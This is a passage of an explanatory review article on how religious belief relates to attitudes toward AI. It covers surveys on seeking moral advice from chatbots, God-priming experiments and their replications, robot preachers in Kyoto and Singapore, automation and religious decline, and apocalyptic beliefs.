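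The main reason seems to be that religious people seek moral advice more often from all kinds of sources. Zheng and colleagues also asked how often people consulted 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI, and this accounted for 81 percent of the link in the first survey and 66 percent in the second. The researchers had also wondered whether people who believe in objective moral truths care less about who delivers them, and so object less to a machine. Religious people did believe more in such truths, but this explained almost none of the difference.

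Some of the correlation may come from the method. People answered the questions about prayer, chatbots and other advisers on the same scale, and some people tend to choose higher numbers whatever the question. The researchers also didn't control for race, although Black Americans are more religious than average and may use chatbots differently.

Asking a chatbot for advice is also different from trusting it. In the first survey, religious people were more likely to call chatbots trusted authorities on moral questions, even after the controls. In the second, that difference was no longer statistically significant once the controls were added. A churchgoer might ask both ChatGPT and her pastor about a quarrel with her sister, follow the pastor's advice, and still fear what AI will do to the world. Zheng and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues may therefore both be right, because one team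 asked what people do with chatbots and the other asked how they feel about automation.

### Does thinking about God make people trust algorithms?

Surveys can't show whether religion itself changes how people see AI, so some psychologists have run experiments. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight, with 2,462 participants in total. Some participants were prompted to think about God and others to think about something else, and then they were offered recommendations from a human or an AI. Those who had thought about God were more willing to consider the AI's advice. Karataş and Cutright suggest that thinking about God makes people feel small, and that this reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they become less attached to human advisers.

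Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five experiments that Karataş and Cutright had run online and found no evidence that thinking about God made people more accepting of AI. An entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, lists correlations between 0.00 and 0.03. Even a correlation of 0.03 would mean that thinking about God accounts for less than a tenth of one percent of the variation in people's choices.

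Karataş and Cutright, who wrote the original paper, replied in *Reply to Moore et al* (2024) that two things might matter: whether participants followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI. Either could be relevant, but if the effect appears only in people who hold certain attitudes and follow the instructions closely, it is much narrower than the original title suggests.

Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments or test a further set of data on the use of automated financial advisers by 53,563 people in 21 countries. These people were not assigned to think about God, so differences in age, education and country could again explain any link between religion and use of the advisers.

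The first step of the explanation has some independent support. In *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences*, a preprint on Christians and Shintoists in Japan, writing about God consistently made people feel smaller. But feeling small before God does not necessarily make people prefer software to their doctor. Experiments of this kind also have a poor record. Nine earlier studies all found that reminders of God make people take more risks, but *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* repeated two of them with 1,104 participants and found no effect. On present evidence, briefly thinking about God probably has little or no effect on people's trust in AI.

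### Robot preachers

Experiments in real temples have produced stronger results. Since 2019 a robot called Mindar, built to look like the Buddhist deity of mercy, has preached at Kodaiji, a 400-year-old temple in Kyoto. For *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human priest, leaving out those who had come specially to see the robot. They paid each visitor 1,000 yen, about $8, and invited them to give some of it to the temple.

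Eighty percent of those who had heard the human priest gave something, compared with 68 percent of those who had heard Mindar. Visitors also rated the priest as more credible, by 3.51 to 3.12 on a five-point scale. Psychologists usually call a difference of this size, 0.45 standard deviations, small to medium.

The researchers had not assigned visitors to a preacher at random, and the two groups were already very different. Only 39 percent of Mindar's listeners believed in God, compared with 62 percent of the priest's. The gap in donations remained when the researchers controlled for belief, but the sermons also differed, and only Mindar's had special effects.

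The team's second study, in a Taoist temple in Singapore, fixed most of these problems. A robot and a human delivered the same sermon from the *Tao Te Ching* on different days, in random order. Among the 239 visitors, those who heard the robot donated about 27 percent less than those who heard the human, were less willing to hand out leaflets, and found both the preacher and the temple less credible. But the study lasted only two weeks, and visitors on the same day shared the same weather and crowd, so a few unusual days could have skewed the result despite the number of visitors.

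The researchers think people learn religion best from someone who visibly makes sacrifices for it, such as fasting or staying celibate, and a robot makes none. This explanation fits what happened in Kyoto, where the robot mainly put off visitors who thought highly of human preachers. Dislike of a robot preacher is therefore poor evidence of dislike of AI in general, and the same visitors might accept a robot that cleans the temple.

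### Does AI make people less religious?

If religious people are less favourable to automation, it may be because religion makes them wary. It may also be because people who work with AI and like it tend to lose their religion, so those who remain religious are more wary on average. The main studies in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* partly support the second explanation.

The first comparison covered 68 countries from 2006 to 2019. In countries with many industrial robots, the share of people who called religion important in their daily lives fell by about 3 percent per decade, while in countries with few robots it hardly changed. The result held after controlling for income per person, mobile phones and access to electricity. But industrial robots mostly weld and lift things, and it is not obvious why they would weaken religious belief among people who don't work with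 them.

They then followed New Zealanders over 11 years. People whose occupations involve more programming, used as a stand-in for exposure to AI, were less likely to believe in God. To check whether this was only because unbelievers become programmers, the researchers looked at 5,542 people who had answered at least six times. The same person's belief also tended to be weaker when their job involved more programming. That link was only about a quarter as strong as the link across different people, so most of the pattern probably comes from who chooses which job.

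In the last study, 1,400 people read about three advances either in AI or in other sciences, and those who read about AI reported less religious conviction. The difference was much larger among religious participants. However, the researchers asked people directly whether each advance had increased or decreased their conviction, and someone who has just read about ChatGPT may well guess which answer they expect. The study also measured conviction only right after the reading, and people who feel doubt then may still go to church.

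### What Christians and Buddhists wrote online

The Australian sociologist Laurence Tamatea studied what believers wrote about AI online without being prompted by a pollster. *Online Buddhist and Christian Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (Tamatea 2010) compares Buddhist posts with Christian posts from his earlier study. Between June and October 2007, he searched Google's web pages and discussion groups for "artificial intelligence" together with "Buddhism" or "Buddhist". He left out "transhumanist" because he assumed that Buddhist transhumanists would already be enthusiasts.

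He sorted the posts by three Christian accounts of the image of God. On the substantive account, humans are like God because of something they have, such as reason or a soul. On the functional account, they are like God because they rule the earth on his behalf. On the relational account, they are like God because they can have a relationship with him and one another. He then analysed the language of the posts to find out what the writers were trying to defend.

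The Christians mostly relied on the first two accounts and feared AI. They described it as playing God or as a sign of the end times, and expected it to turn out badly. The Buddhists were much calmer. Some cited the Dalai Lama to argue that consciousness could enter a computer. One, using the name Dharma Troll, asked why only "meat-heads" should be conscious, and another wanted to "free the androids". The Buddhists were angry mainly with each other, and accused opponents of "soulism", the error of believing in a permanent soul. Tamatea points out that many of them treated consciousness as something that enters the body at birth and leaves at death, so it played much the same role in their arguments as the soul they rejected.

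Tamatea gives no count of posts or writers, and many of the quotations come from a few people, including Dharma Troll. Nobody can check that the writers were Buddhists or Christians, and he suspects that most of the Buddhists were Westerners. People untroubled by AI also have less reason to post about it. The study is useful for seeing how believers argued, but not for estimating how many of them were afraid.

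Science on Religion's *The threat of artificial intelligence* (2010) objects that Tamatea may have exaggerated the threat to the image of God. Intelligent aliens would raise the same difficulty, and many theologians would grant that aliens and AIs could bear the image too. This is a good point about theology, but Tamatea was describing the fears of people online, who may not have read those theologians.

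### People who expect the world to end

Belief that the world will end soon is much more common than the small audiences for prophecy about AI might suggest. According to UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. In their American sample of 1,409, nearly a third said the world would end within their lifetime. That figure includes people who expect humans to cause the end, so it doesn't measure only belief in the prophecies of Revelation.

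*End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, by Billet's team, examines whether beliefs about the end of the world change how people see threats to humanity. The team separately measured how near people think the end is, whether they expect humans or God to cause it, how much they think they can personally affect it, and whether they welcome it. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, lists AI among the threats that people see differently depending on these beliefs. According to Particle.news' *Study Finds Apocalyptic Beliefs Widespread in North America*, Americans who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw greater risks and were more willing to support sweeping action.

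This is almost true by definition, because anyone who thinks humans will soon destroy the world must think that something humans do is very dangerous. People may also come to the general belief through a particular worry, for example if they read about AI and conclude that humanity is finished. More surprisingly, Billet told DW that believers who think they have a role in the apocalypse and expect a utopia afterwards can tolerate threats that distress other people. If so, some of the people most certain that the end is coming may be among the least upset by warnings about AI.

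It is hard to tell how sincere people are when they tell pollsters that the world will end soon. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people worldwide thought the end was near and 8 percent expected it that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. Few of them seem to have acted on the belief by, for example, taking out large loans they never expected to repay. Pollsters could test sincerity better by asking people what they have done in response, such as whether they have stopped saving for old age.

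### Who is missing

Muslims and Buddhists are almost absent from this research. Each of Zheng and colleagues' surveys included four Muslims and three Buddhists. The visitors to Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple, may not all have been Buddhists, since many Japanese take part in both Buddhist and Shinto practices without belonging to either religion. Attitudes in Japan may also be unusual. Geraci describes Shinto priests performing rituals when factories installed their first robots. The results from Kyoto may therefore not hold in Thailand or Sri Lanka.

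The best evidence from a Muslim-majority country is a study of 238 workers, most of them Muslim, at an Indonesian manufacturing plant that was introducing AI. Jackson and colleagues found that workers with more exposure to AI reported less religious feeling and practice a little later, with a correlation of −0.24. The link remained when the researchers controlled for how religious the workers had been at the start. But the study lasted only three weeks, covered a single plant, and did not measure what the workers thought of AI.

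Filling the gap would take larger samples than most psychologists use. To detect the eight-point difference in the invented example, a pollster needs about 600 people in each group. Finding 600 people who call themselves secular would be hard in Indonesia, so a pollster there would do better to compare people who pray five times a day with people who pray less often. The two groups would need to be similar in age and education. The questions should cover superintelligence as well as chatbots, because someone who is glad of a chatbot's help with a letter may feel very differently about a machine smarter than any human.
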